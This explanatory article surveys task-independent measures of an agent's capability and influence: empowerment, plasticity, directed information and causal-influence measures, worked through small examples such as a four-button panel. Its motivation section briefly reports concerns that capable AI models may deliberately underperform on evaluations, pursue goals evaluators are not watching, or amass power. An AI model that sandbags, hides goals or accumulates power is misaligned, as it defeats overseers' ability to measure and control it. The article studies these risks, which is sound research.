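# Measuring an agent's capability and influence without a list of tasks

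## What it means to measure an agent without listing its tasks

In computer science and economics, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a person, a chess program, a warehouse robot, and a language model that can browse the web and run code. People usually find out how capable an agent is by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. In AI research, a standard set of such tasks is called a benchmark. Researchers can also measure an agent without listing tasks, by working out how much it can affect, how many options it has, or how well it could do across a very wide range of goals, most of which nobody has written down.

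Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* with a corkscrew. Most people would say they are better off owning one, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't compared how the rest of their lives would go with and without it. Most would also rather be free than in prison. Salge and colleagues suggest that both preferences reflect preparedness, the idea that, other things being equal, it is good to keep one's options open. Empowerment, the measure they describe, quantifies this preparedness. They call it task-independent because it depends on how the agent's body and tools fit into its world, not on any particular goal.

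### Why anyone would want such a measure

Part of the reason is money. METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI models, rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete take human experts, so it has to pay experts to do the tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer who was free for a month. In AXRP's podcast episode *47* (2026), recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein guessed that the human timings for METR's main set of tasks had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He added that creating the tasks had cost more.

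Task lists also become less useful as models improve. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even an enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated by February, because the best models solved so much of it that evaluators could no longer measure their capability precisely. Lee gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR rated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 saturated, with the leading models' scores too close to separate reliably. The problem persisted in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in a METR update on public models titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that measuring those capabilities was becoming more difficult.

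None of this rules out task lists. Evaluators can write harder tasks, and the alternatives are demanding too, since they need either a model of the agent's world or a large record of its behaviour. It is harder to make up for abilities that the list leaves out. Benchmark tasks, as Lee points out, tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and a lot of human work is none of those things. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) raises the safety worry that an evaluator who watches for a few end goals may fail to notice an agent pursuing a different one.

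On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, described an AI that needs five skills before it can drive its own improvement. Gaining the fifth skill matters enormously, but a test that covers only the first four will not register it. Rein granted the point but said that scores on a varied set of tasks should correlate with abilities the set leaves out, though METR had not yet checked this against tasks held back for being different in kind. His view seems reasonable, but it depends on how abilities are correlated. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines an agent's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a probability distribution μ, so a system is only ever general relative to some μ.

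Task scores are also hard to interpret when nobody knows the agent's goals. A chess player who deliberately loses looks like a weak player. METR warns that capable models may similarly hold back on evaluations, in which case a low score reflects the model's aims as well as its ability. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) approaches the problem by looking at power. Recognising an AI that is amassing power, or people who are gradually losing theirs, requires a way to measure power, and a count of completed tasks is a poor guide to it.

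A benchmark that hides the task from the agent still depends on a task its designers chose. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small interactive environments, the test-taker must work out the objective without being told it, but the designers still chose that objective.

### A panel with four buttons

The measures are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work by hand. A room has a lamp, a door, and a panel with four buttons, one for each combination: lamp off and door shut, lamp off and door open, lamp on and door shut, lamp on and door open. At the start, the lamp is off and the door is shut. The agent presses one button, once, and the lamp and door immediately and permanently switch to the combination on its label.

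A *state* is a full description of the situation at a chosen level of detail. Here it includes the lamp, the door, and whether the agent has used its one press, since that affects what can still happen. An *action* is pressing a particular button. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and it may involve chance. "Press on-and-open" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin and press on-and-open if it lands heads, off-and-shut if it lands tails". For a language model, Song and colleagues treat the policy as depending on both the model and the prompt, including any memory and written reasoning in the prompt. The same model can therefore be two different agents under two different prompts.

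A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. Someone who wants light might give 1 to every state with the lamp on and 0 to the rest, and someone who wants privacy might give 1 to every state with the door shut and 0 to the rest. An agent can receive rewards at many steps, and *discounting* makes the later ones count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whereas without discounting the sum would be infinite.

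The last piece of vocabulary is *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin; an even choice among four things holds two bits. In general the uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of its values, and the mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces it on average:

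I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup and a friend peeks and reports the result. The report carries one bit about the coin if the friend always tells the truth, and none if the friend answers at random. If the friend is right three times in four, halfway between those two cases, the report carries only about 0.19 bits. If the coin has two heads, even an honest report carries no information, because there was nothing to find out. Similarly, an agent that always does the same thing has no variation in its actions for later events to reflect.

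Real actions sometimes misfire, so the panel has a noisy variant with a lamp, no door, and two buttons, On and Off. Pressing a button puts the lamp in the matching state nine times in ten, and in the opposite state otherwise. As before, the agent presses once and the lamp stays in the resulting state.

### The reachable set

The agent's *reachable set* fully describes what it can do at either panel. This is the set of all probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from where it stands.

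On the four-button panel, each button leads to a different outcome with certainty. The agent can also choose at random, pressing the buttons with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and the four outcomes then have those same probabilities. So the reachable set contains every probability distribution over the four outcomes. This set forms a tetrahedron, where one outcome is certain at each corner and all four are equally likely at the centre.

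The noisy lamp gives the agent less to work with. If it presses On with probability q, the lamp ends up lit with probability

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

which runs from 0.1 to 0.9 as q runs from 0 to 1. The reachable set is the stretch of distributions between those two ends. A lamp that is certainly on lies outside it, whatever the agent does.

If someone cuts the wires behind a panel, the agent's reachable set shrinks to a single point, because the room stays as it is whichever button the agent presses. The set also shrinks to a single point just after the agent presses a button on a working panel, because the result is permanent. A reachable set therefore describes an agent at a particular moment, and the agent's own actions can shrink it.

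Each measure in the family turns this set, or the agent's use of it, into a number or a ranking. A measure can be based on how distinguishable the set's members are, how many options worth having it contains, or how good its best member is under each of many reward functions. It can also be based on which member the agent chooses.

### Competence, position and exercised influence

It is easy to confuse the set with its use, and three things in particular are often mixed up. An agent's *competence* is what its own policy achieves. Its *position* is what the best policy could achieve from the agent's current state. Its *exercised influence* is what its actions actually changed.

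Someone who cannot read the labels has as good a position at the four-button panel as anyone else, and poor competence. A fluent reader in front of a dead panel has the reverse problem. A reader who wants the room dark and private will press off-and-shut on a working panel, which is a complete success from a fine position, and the room stays exactly as it was. Someone who presses at random changes the room three times in four, yet brings about any particular combination only once in four. (The comparison here is with the room before the press. Other baselines are possible, and they can give other answers.)

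Loose wording adds to the confusion between having influence and using it. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as "how much control or influence" an agent has, a phrase quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). The mathematical definition is clearer, because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent might choose its actions and so measures the influence available to it. Salge and colleagues state that empowerment concerns the agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent is doing so. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the link between a body and its environment, and adds that the policy a machine actually runs may fall short of it. Song and colleagues score language-model agents under the policies they actually follow, so their measure is one of exercised influence.

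Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a person whose goal is hidden from a machine meant to help them. They prove that the person's empowerment is at least as large as the information that flows from the person's actual actions to what happens, and that this information is at least as large as what an observer could learn about the goal from watching. The person's chances of attaining their goals, if they pursued them, set a lower bound on what the observer could learn. None of these guarantees holds in reverse. For example, a person can have vast empowerment while nothing that happens reveals what they want. They can also fail to get what they want even when events reveal exactly what it is.

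The panel shows the second case. Suppose it is rewired so that every button produces the combination on some other button's label. A person who trusts the labels would then fail at every goal they might have. But the reachable set is still the same tetrahedron, the person's presses still determine what happens, and an onlooker who knew the wiring could infer the goal from the lamp and the door. The quantities don't agree closely even when neither kind of failure is possible. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments designed to exclude both. The scores for empowerment, revelation and attainment correlated, but they picked out the same best state only about half the time.

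Other authors divide these concepts differently, sometimes using the same terms. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) separate capability, generality and control. They use control to mean something close to predictability, so an agent has more control if it is likely to visit fewer different states on the tasks it succeeds at. They expect an agent that moves around a grid at random to have very little control. In the sense used here, though, that agent has a good deal of influence, because each step determines which square it stands on next, even though it has no use for that influence.

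### Which outcomes count as different

The reachable set of the four-button panel was a tetrahedron because the description of the room used two variables, lamp and door, with two values each, which gave four outcomes. Suppose someone who cares only about light describes the room by its lamp alone. Two of the buttons now lead to "on" and two to "off", and the reachable set becomes a line from certainly off to certainly on, even though the wiring and what the agent can do haven't changed.

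Researchers who apply such a measure always choose which parts of the future state count, though the choice can look like a technical detail. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a matrix C, a "sensor" that selects those parts from the future state X, so that the measure applies only to Y = CX. If X lists the lamp and then the door, the matrix (1 0) keeps the lamp and drops the door. Salge and colleagues call empowerment task-independent, but they acknowledge that anyone applying it must still make several choices, which can affect the result.

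The choice has practical consequences. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a machine that maximises a person's empowerment can give them an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to all their goals, instead of one that would let them attain every goal they might have. For example, a person locked in a room with a thousand coloured lights they can set at will has a great deal of empowerment if each pattern of lights counts as a separate outcome, but very little if all the patterns count as the same outcome.

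Before any of the existing measures can produce a number, someone has to decide which outcomes count as different. An evaluator with a task list makes the corresponding choice openly, by writing the tasks. Without a list, the choice is part of how the world is described and is easier to overlook. It raises the question of how much of the number depends on the agent and how much on the person who drew the distinctions. Whether any measure could avoid the choice altogether is disputed.

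## Empowerment: how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next

Engineers who want a machine to adapt by itself usually write a utility function, which scores situations, but they have to write a new one for each task and each body. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single function that would serve any organism or robot. They started from things that creatures seem to pursue whatever their other goals are. Chimpanzees compete for status, people and states compete for money and power, and players of the board game Othello benefit from mobility, the number of moves available to them. In each case, success leaves an agent able to do many different things later, so an agent with no better idea of what to do could reasonably seek such situations.

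To measure empowerment, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv borrowed the psychologist James Gibson's view that animals see the world in terms of what they can perceive and do. Their definition therefore uses only the agent's actuators, through which it acts, and its sensors. An agent with a hundred actions has no control if its sensors read the same after all of them. If it can reliably bring about two results that it can tell apart, it has two options. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) later described the quantity as the options "available and visible to the organism".

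### Actions as a message

The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. A sender transmits a signal, a receiver gets a possibly garbled version, and the *capacity* of the channel between them is the most information that one use of it can carry. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as both sender and receiver. It writes a message into the world by acting and reads it back through its sensor n steps later. Its n-step empowerment in the current state is

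Eₙ = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the A's are the n actions, S is the sensor reading that follows them, and the maximum runs over every probability distribution p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) that the agent could use to pick its sequence of actions.

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so it depends only on the probability of each sensor reading after each sequence of actions, not on the agent's habits. Salge and colleagues add that these probabilities must describe what happens when someone intervenes to set the actions. For example, if a timer turns on a lamp at dusk and the owner happens to press a dead switch at the same time every evening, records of presses and light will match perfectly even though the switch does nothing.

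The maximising distribution is used only to score states, not to choose actions. The empowerment-seeking agent in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), for example, scores each state it could reach in one step and moves to the one with the highest score, choosing at random between ties.

### Working out the number

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has only one result, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information, H(S) − H(S | A), reduces to H(S). H(S) is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach.

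The four-button panel has four such readings, so an agent that senses both the lamp and the door has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. An agent that senses only the lamp has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the press, only one reading is possible, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

Pressing On half the time and Off half the time makes the noisy lamp's state as uncertain as it can be, at 1 bit. Someone who knows which button the agent pressed is still uncertain about its state by −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The difference is about 0.53 bits.

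Klyubin and colleagues did the same calculation for an endless grid, where an agent senses its position and can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring squares. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, so its 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Near an immovable box, empowerment drops as low as 5.86 bits because the box blocks some routes. In a walled maze of 100 cells, the cells with high 10-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to every other cell. This is a little surprising, because the calculation is local while average distance depends on the whole maze. Salge and colleagues say that nobody has worked out when a local calculation like this reflects a global property.

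With noise, the best mixture of actions is rarely obvious. The standard way to find it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess step by step:

1. Give every sequence of actions the same probability.
2. Work out p(s), the overall odds of each sensor reading under that mixture.
3. For each sequence a, measure how far its own results depart from the overall odds: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)].
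4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and go back to step 2. Stop when the average of d(a), which is the current estimate of empowerment, has settled.

Suppose the noisy lamp gains a third button, Maybe, that lights it half the time. The algorithm starts by giving each button a probability of one third, which makes the lamp equally likely to be lit or unlit. Pressing On or Off shifts those odds by 0.53 bits, while pressing Maybe leaves them even. After one round, Maybe's probability has fallen from 33% to 26%, and after ten rounds it is about 1%. The estimate rises from 0.35 bits towards 0.53, the figure for the lamp without the extra button.

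Empowerment is hard to compute over many steps because there are so many possible action sequences. With five actions available at each step, there are almost ten million ten-step sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and extends those from wherever they end.

Noise can remove most of an agent's influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed the capacity of 50,000 random one-step states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, whereas an agent able to pick any of the five outcomes would have 2.32 bits.

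### Feedback, and the policy the agent follows

The original definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent commits to all n actions in advance and observes only the final state. Real agents observe as they act, which can help a lot. Suppose someone must press a button on the noisy lamp and may then either press again or leave the lamp alone. If they have to decide in advance, they get the lamp into the state they want at most nine times in ten, because its final state depends only on the last press. If they can look after the first press, they press again only when it has failed, and they succeed 99 times in 100. Someone using the lamp's final state to send a yes or a no would then transmit 0.92 bits instead of 0.53.

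Ordinary mutual information misbehaves once an agent reacts to what it sees. Take a disconnected panel and a lamp that goes on or off at random every minute, and a person who each minute presses the button matching what the lamp last did. The presses and the lamp share nearly a bit per minute, yet the person controls nothing. *Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, removes the false credit:

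I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Here Oᵢ is the observation that follows action Aᵢ. Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations give. For the person copying the lamp, every term is zero.

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, defined empowerment with feedback as the maximum of directed information over policies that may react to observations. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, it is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, because a policy that may react to observations can also ignore them. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings and the extra computation to be considerable. In the lamp example, though, the difference is large after a single observation.

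*Effective empowerment*, the version Song and colleagues estimate for language models, drops the maximum and uses the agent's actual policy. Someone at the four-button panel who always presses on-and-open gets what they want but scores 0 bits, while someone who presses at random scores the full 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that, given its goal, an agent that pursues the goal deterministically generates no directed information. If an observer doesn't know which of the four combinations the person wants and considers all four equally likely, the same behaviour scores 2 bits. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether an agent is helpless or single-minded.

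### Plasticity, or influence in the other direction

When the person copies the flickering lamp, all the information flows from the lamp to the person. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a May 2025 paper by David Abel and colleagues, calls this flow *plasticity* and defines it as the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions. It measures how much the agent's behavior depends on what it sees.

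Massey's formula requires both sequences to have the same length and to begin at the start of time, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to measure an agent halfway through its learning. Abel and colleagues therefore define a *generalised directed information* from any stretch of one sequence, running from step a to step b, to any stretch of another, running from c to d:

I(X from a to b → Y from c to d) = Σᵢ I(X from a to min(b, i); Yᵢ | X before a, Y before i)

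with i running from the larger of a and c up to d. Conditioning on the past matters because an event before the window could have caused both the X's and the Y's inside it.

We can treat an agent and its environment as the same kind of object. An agent takes in observations and emits actions, and an environment takes in actions and emits observations, so swapping the labels turns one into the other. For any given pair, the agent's plasticity (how much its observations influence its actions) is therefore the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment is the environment's plasticity. In a two-player poker game, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both Alice's empowerment and Bob's plasticity.

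The influence of actions on observations also competes with the influence of observations on actions. Over a given pair of windows, the information flows in the two directions add up exactly to the (conditional) mutual information between actions and observations. Over T steps, that total cannot exceed T log₂ n, where n is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. (The published bound uses b − a for T, but a window from a to b inclusive has b − a + 1 steps.) Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, a coin toss sets the light and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn most from the light there. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has the most influence over it.

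The trade-off holds only over matching windows, so an agent can alternate between learning and steering. It also concerns only the flows that actually occur between one agent and one environment, and leaves open how much the agent could learn or steer elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that its definition has the odd consequence of giving every agent zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, however attentively the agent responds, because its own past actions already fix everything it sees.

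A *Bellman equation* expresses the value of a situation as an immediate payoff plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, which lets a planner avoid listing every long sequence. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, derived a counterpart to the existing Bellman equation for empowerment. Plasticity is still hard to compute because the agent can't optimise its response to each possible next state separately, since the information in any response depends on the overall mixture of responses. With four actions and fifteen possible next states, a naive search would cover about a billion combinations, so Lucas and Precup prune it with a method for packing problems.

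In the smallest test, a world of two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The current state fully determined its action, so the actions added no information beyond the state. In a larger test, the agent could cross a bridge to either a room it could navigate freely or a room where every move took it to a random position. It chose the random room. The equation matches the definition only approximately, because policies with equal values under it still differed in total plasticity.

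### How far ahead, and through which sensors

Anyone computing empowerment has to choose a horizon of n steps, and the choice can change which states score well. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room may score the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the 100-cell maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. They call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because all places look alike to an agent that can do everything.

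Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, object that the horizon is arbitrary and that lengthening it may not help, because the score may never converge. For example, an agent might start in a lobby with two corridors, each of which leads only back to the lobby. However large n gets, the score alternates between 1 bit when n is odd, because the agent can be in either corridor, and 0 when n is even, because it must be in the lobby.

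They also object that the measure depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose a traveller spends Saturday in one of two towns and Sunday in one of two others. In one country, the choice of Saturday's town fixes Sunday's, and in another the traveller can combine them freely. One-step and two-step empowerment are both 1 bit in each country, but only the second always lets someone with a favourite town for each day visit both.

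Turner and colleagues concede that measuring the whole path could fix this, and the versions that use directed information measure it this way. The first country then scores 1 bit and the second 2. In the lobby, the score per step settles at half a bit. But the fix changes the quantity a good deal. On the open grid, five steps can end on 61 squares but follow 3,125 different paths, so the 5-step figure jumps from 5.93 bits to 11.6. Abel and colleagues present the original definition as a special case of theirs, but their proof yields the version that counts every observation along the way.

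The choice of sensors matters just as much. When Klyubin and colleagues let their agent push the box and sense its position, 5-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box weren't there. The agent could affect the world in the same ways in both cases, but empowerment counts only the influence an agent can perceive. This has the advantage of defining outcomes by something about the agent rather than by an observer's preferences. But it makes empowerment a poor guide to side effects, since damage the agent cannot sense doesn't raise its score.

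An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its current situation. Suppose somebody crosses the wires of a perfectly reliable two-button lamp on half of all days, so that On turns it off and Off turns it on. Averaged over days, pressing either button lights the lamp half the time, so an agent that can't tell which kind of day it is has 0 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can tell has 1 bit every day. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about the context never lowers average empowerment and may raise it.

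### Does it matter how the actions are encoded?

Adding a duplicate of an existing action does not change empowerment. If the panel gains a fifth button that does the same as on-and-open, empowerment stays at 2 bits, because the probability given to the old button in the maximisation can be divided between the two. Klyubin and colleagues observe that all action sequences with the same effect on the sensor collapse into a single "meta-action".

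More generally, the actions affect empowerment only by determining the reachable set. The Maybe button added nothing to the noisy lamp because tossing a coin between On and Off already has the same effect. A new action can raise empowerment only if it makes a new distribution over outcomes reachable. A button that lights the lamp every time would do this, raising the noisy lamp's empowerment from 0.53 bits to 0.76.

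Effective empowerment can change when an action is duplicated. On a reliable lamp with one On and one Off button, someone who presses at random has 1 bit of effective empowerment. If a second On button is added, the same person lights the lamp two times in three and has only 0.92 bits, even though the lamp can still be switched on and off just as reliably. An evaluator who generates an agent's behaviour by sampling evenly from a list of actions should therefore expect the score to depend on how the list is written.

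Even with the maximum in place, empowerment depends on some choices about how to encode actions. One is what counts as a single action. On the open grid, the agent's 1-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits if each action is one move, and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits if each action is a pair of moves. Another is how to treat actions that fail. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* notes that the usual convention keeps the same actions everywhere and treats walking into a wall as staying put. Under that convention, an agent with four moves and no way to rest has four possible outcomes beside a wall, the same as in the open, but it would have only three if the blocked move were deleted.

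Continuous actions are harder to handle. An agent that could set and read a dial with perfect precision would have infinite empowerment, so researchers add noise and limit the strength of the actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds the noise at the sensor for this reason. The common approximation that Salge and colleagues describe treats the world as several independent channels, each contributing ½ log₂(1 + σP) bits, where σ is how strongly the channel responds and P is its share of the power budget.

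The size of that budget can reverse the ranking of two states. On a total budget of 0.1, a state with one channel of σ = 10 scores 0.50 bits and a state with two channels, each of σ = 4, scores 0.26. On a budget of 10, they score 3.33 and 4.39 bits. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal with a motorised pendulum. Under a tight budget, a controller designed to increase empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it, but under some looser budgets it left the pendulum hanging.

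### Many poor options against one excellent one

Empowerment counts the distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of how good they are. A prisoner who can choose among eight equally grim cells has 3 bits of empowerment, while someone whose only option is a door that always leads to safety has zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a numerical example to show that empowerment can be higher for useless influence than for useful influence. A robot can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the person's four possible goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The second interface lets the person reach whichever of the four goals they have. They can reach it at any of the three steps or not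 at all, which makes 13 possible histories across the four goals, or about 3.70 bits. The ranking is the same if only the final state counts, since the switches can end in 64 patterns (6 bits) and the useful interface in five states (2.32 bits).

Options can also be poor because they are unreliable. An agent might have sixteen buttons, each of which produces its own outcome half the time and one of the other fifteen outcomes at random the rest of the time. These buttons give the agent about 1.05 bits of empowerment, slightly more than the 1 bit it would get from a perfectly reliable on-off switch, even though the switch is clearly better for someone who needs the light on.

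Klyubin and colleagues advised keeping one's options open on the condition of "everything else being equal". When two situations have about equally good outcomes, counting those outcomes is a sensible way to choose between them. The switchboard doesn't meet that condition, but recognizing this requires information about the person's goals, which the measure leaves out by design.

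## Causal influence: how much an agent's actions do change what happens

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect its surroundings if it chose its actions for that purpose, but most agents choose their actions for other reasons. Suppose someone at the four-button panel presses on-and-open with probability 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other three buttons. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, but the mutual information between the button pressed and the resulting state of the room is only about 0.63 bits. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) calls the smaller figure factual influence and the larger one potential influence. It favors the factual figure because the potential one can depend on actions that almost never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from data. That choice suits a scientist studying an existing process,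 but an evaluator worried about what an agent might one day do has reason to prefer the potential figure, since the rare actions may be the ones that matter.

### Setting an action instead of observing it

Neither figure measures influence unless the actions cause the outcomes. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. All the drivers do so, but they would have done so anyway, so nobody would take this as evidence of power over them. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power, because the cars would otherwise have gone straight on.

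*Intervention* separates the two cases. An investigator sets the agent's action, disconnecting it from whatever normally determines it, and looks at what happens next. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of outcome y when someone sets the action to x, while P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x occurred on its own.

An action's observed association with an outcome can have the opposite sign from its causal effect. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that older people request more often and that works less well for them. With invented numbers, suppose half the population is old, and 80% of old people and 20% of young people get the vaccine. It cuts the risk of infection from 40% to 30% for the old and from 10% to 5% for the young. Then 25% of vaccinated people catch the disease, against 16% of the unvaccinated, and the vaccine looks harmful. Age confounds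 this comparison because it affects both who gets the vaccine and who falls ill. If doctors vaccinated everyone, 17.5% would catch the disease, and if they vaccinated no one, 25% would. The difference, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(not x)), is the *average causal effect*, here a drop of 7.5 percentage points.

In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare intervention to putting dye in a river. The dye isn't normally in the water, so any found downstream must have come from the person who poured it in. They add that the comparison is limited because, unlike flows of water, flows of information don't add up.

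### Information flow

Ay and Polani define the information flow from an action X to an outcome Y as

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

where the outer sum covers every x and y, and the inner sum every x′. This is mutual information with interventional probabilities in place of observed ones. The weights p(x) are how often the agent actually takes each action, and replacing them with the most favourable weights would give empowerment. A further version, I(X → Y | do(Z)), also holds a third variable Z fixed by intervention and averages over the values it might have.

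Observation alone is not always enough to determine this quantity. Suppose an analyst and a manager read the same report and always reach the same verdict, which is yes half the time. In one firm, the analyst's verdict settles the matter. In another, it does so only if the manager agrees, and a coin toss settles any disagreement. The two firms' records look identical because the firms differ only in what would happen if the analyst and the manager disagreed, which they never do. Yet Ay and Polani's calculation, with the manager's verdict held fixed, gives a flow from the analyst to the decision of 1 bit in the first firm and about 0.31 bits in the second.

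Directed information has a related weakness. It is correctly zero for a person who merely copies a flickering lamp, but it can also be zero for a person whose actions do change what happens. Suppose two people each have a lamp, and every minute each sets their lamp to the state the other's was in a minute earlier. Each person completely determines what the other does next. But each lamp repeats its state from two minutes before, so its own history already predicts it and the other person's actions add no information. Ay and Polani point out that if the lamps start in opposite states, the record is the same as if each person ignored the other and flipped their own lamp every minute. The information flow is 1 bit when they copy and zero when they flip.

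Janzing and colleagues concede that this test is a little unfair, since no observer could tell the two cases apart. They therefore add occasional copying errors, which reveal who is copying whom. With one error in a hundred, their formulas give about 0.92 bits for each person's influence on the other. Transfer entropy, which is closely related to directed information, gives only about 0.06 bits.

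### Cutting the wire

Janzing and colleagues' own measure treats a causal link as a wire. Someone cuts the wire and feeds the loose end with random values, in the same proportions as the real signal. The strength of the link is how far this changes the behaviour of the whole system, measured by relative entropy, the standard information-theoretic measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. In the vaccine example, cutting the wire means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who wanted one. For an outcome Y with two causes, X and Z, the strength of the link from X is

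C(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [p(y | x, z) / Σ p(x′) p(y | x′, z)]

If X is the only cause of Y, this equals the mutual information between X and Y, so the person who favours on-and-open still scores 0.63 bits.

Philosophers of biology arrived at a similar quantity while asking why some causes, such as DNA, seem more informative than others. A radio's tuning dial has more of what James Woodward calls *causal specificity* than its on-off switch does. Both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the dial allows much finer control. One way to measure specificity is by the mutual information between the settings an experimenter imposes on a cause and the resulting effect. If the experimenter uses every setting equally often, a dial with sixteen stations scores 4 bits and a switch scores 1 bit. If the experimenter leaves the dial on one station 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among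 the other fifteen, the dial's score falls to about 0.86 bits.

Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, objects that measures of this sort mostly capture only one of two meanings of specificity. A cause can also be specific in that each of its values goes with a single effect and each effect with a single value of the cause. The variation of information, H(C | E) + H(E | C) for a cause C and an effect E, is zero when they match one-to-one. If the four-button panel had two buttons for each combination, and someone pressed all eight equally often, the mutual information would stay at 2 bits. The variation of information would rise from 0 to 1 bit, because the state of the room would no longer reveal which button the person had pressed.

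### Two switches and one light

A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when the switches are in different positions, a rule called *exclusive-or*. Suppose Ann and Ben each set one switch by tossing a coin. The light has an even chance of being on whichever way Ben sets his switch, so he appears to have no influence. Ann appears to have none either, although only their two switches affect the light.

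Now suppose Ann still tosses a coin but Ben copies her, so that the light never comes on. The measures give Ben the following influence over the light, in bits except for the average causal effect, which is a difference in probability:

| Measure of Ben's influence | Both toss coins | Ben copies Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 0 |
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 |
| Ay and Polani's flow, Ann's switch left alone | 0 | 0 |
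| Ay and Polani's flow, Ann's switch held fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Janzing and colleagues' link strength | 1 | 1 |

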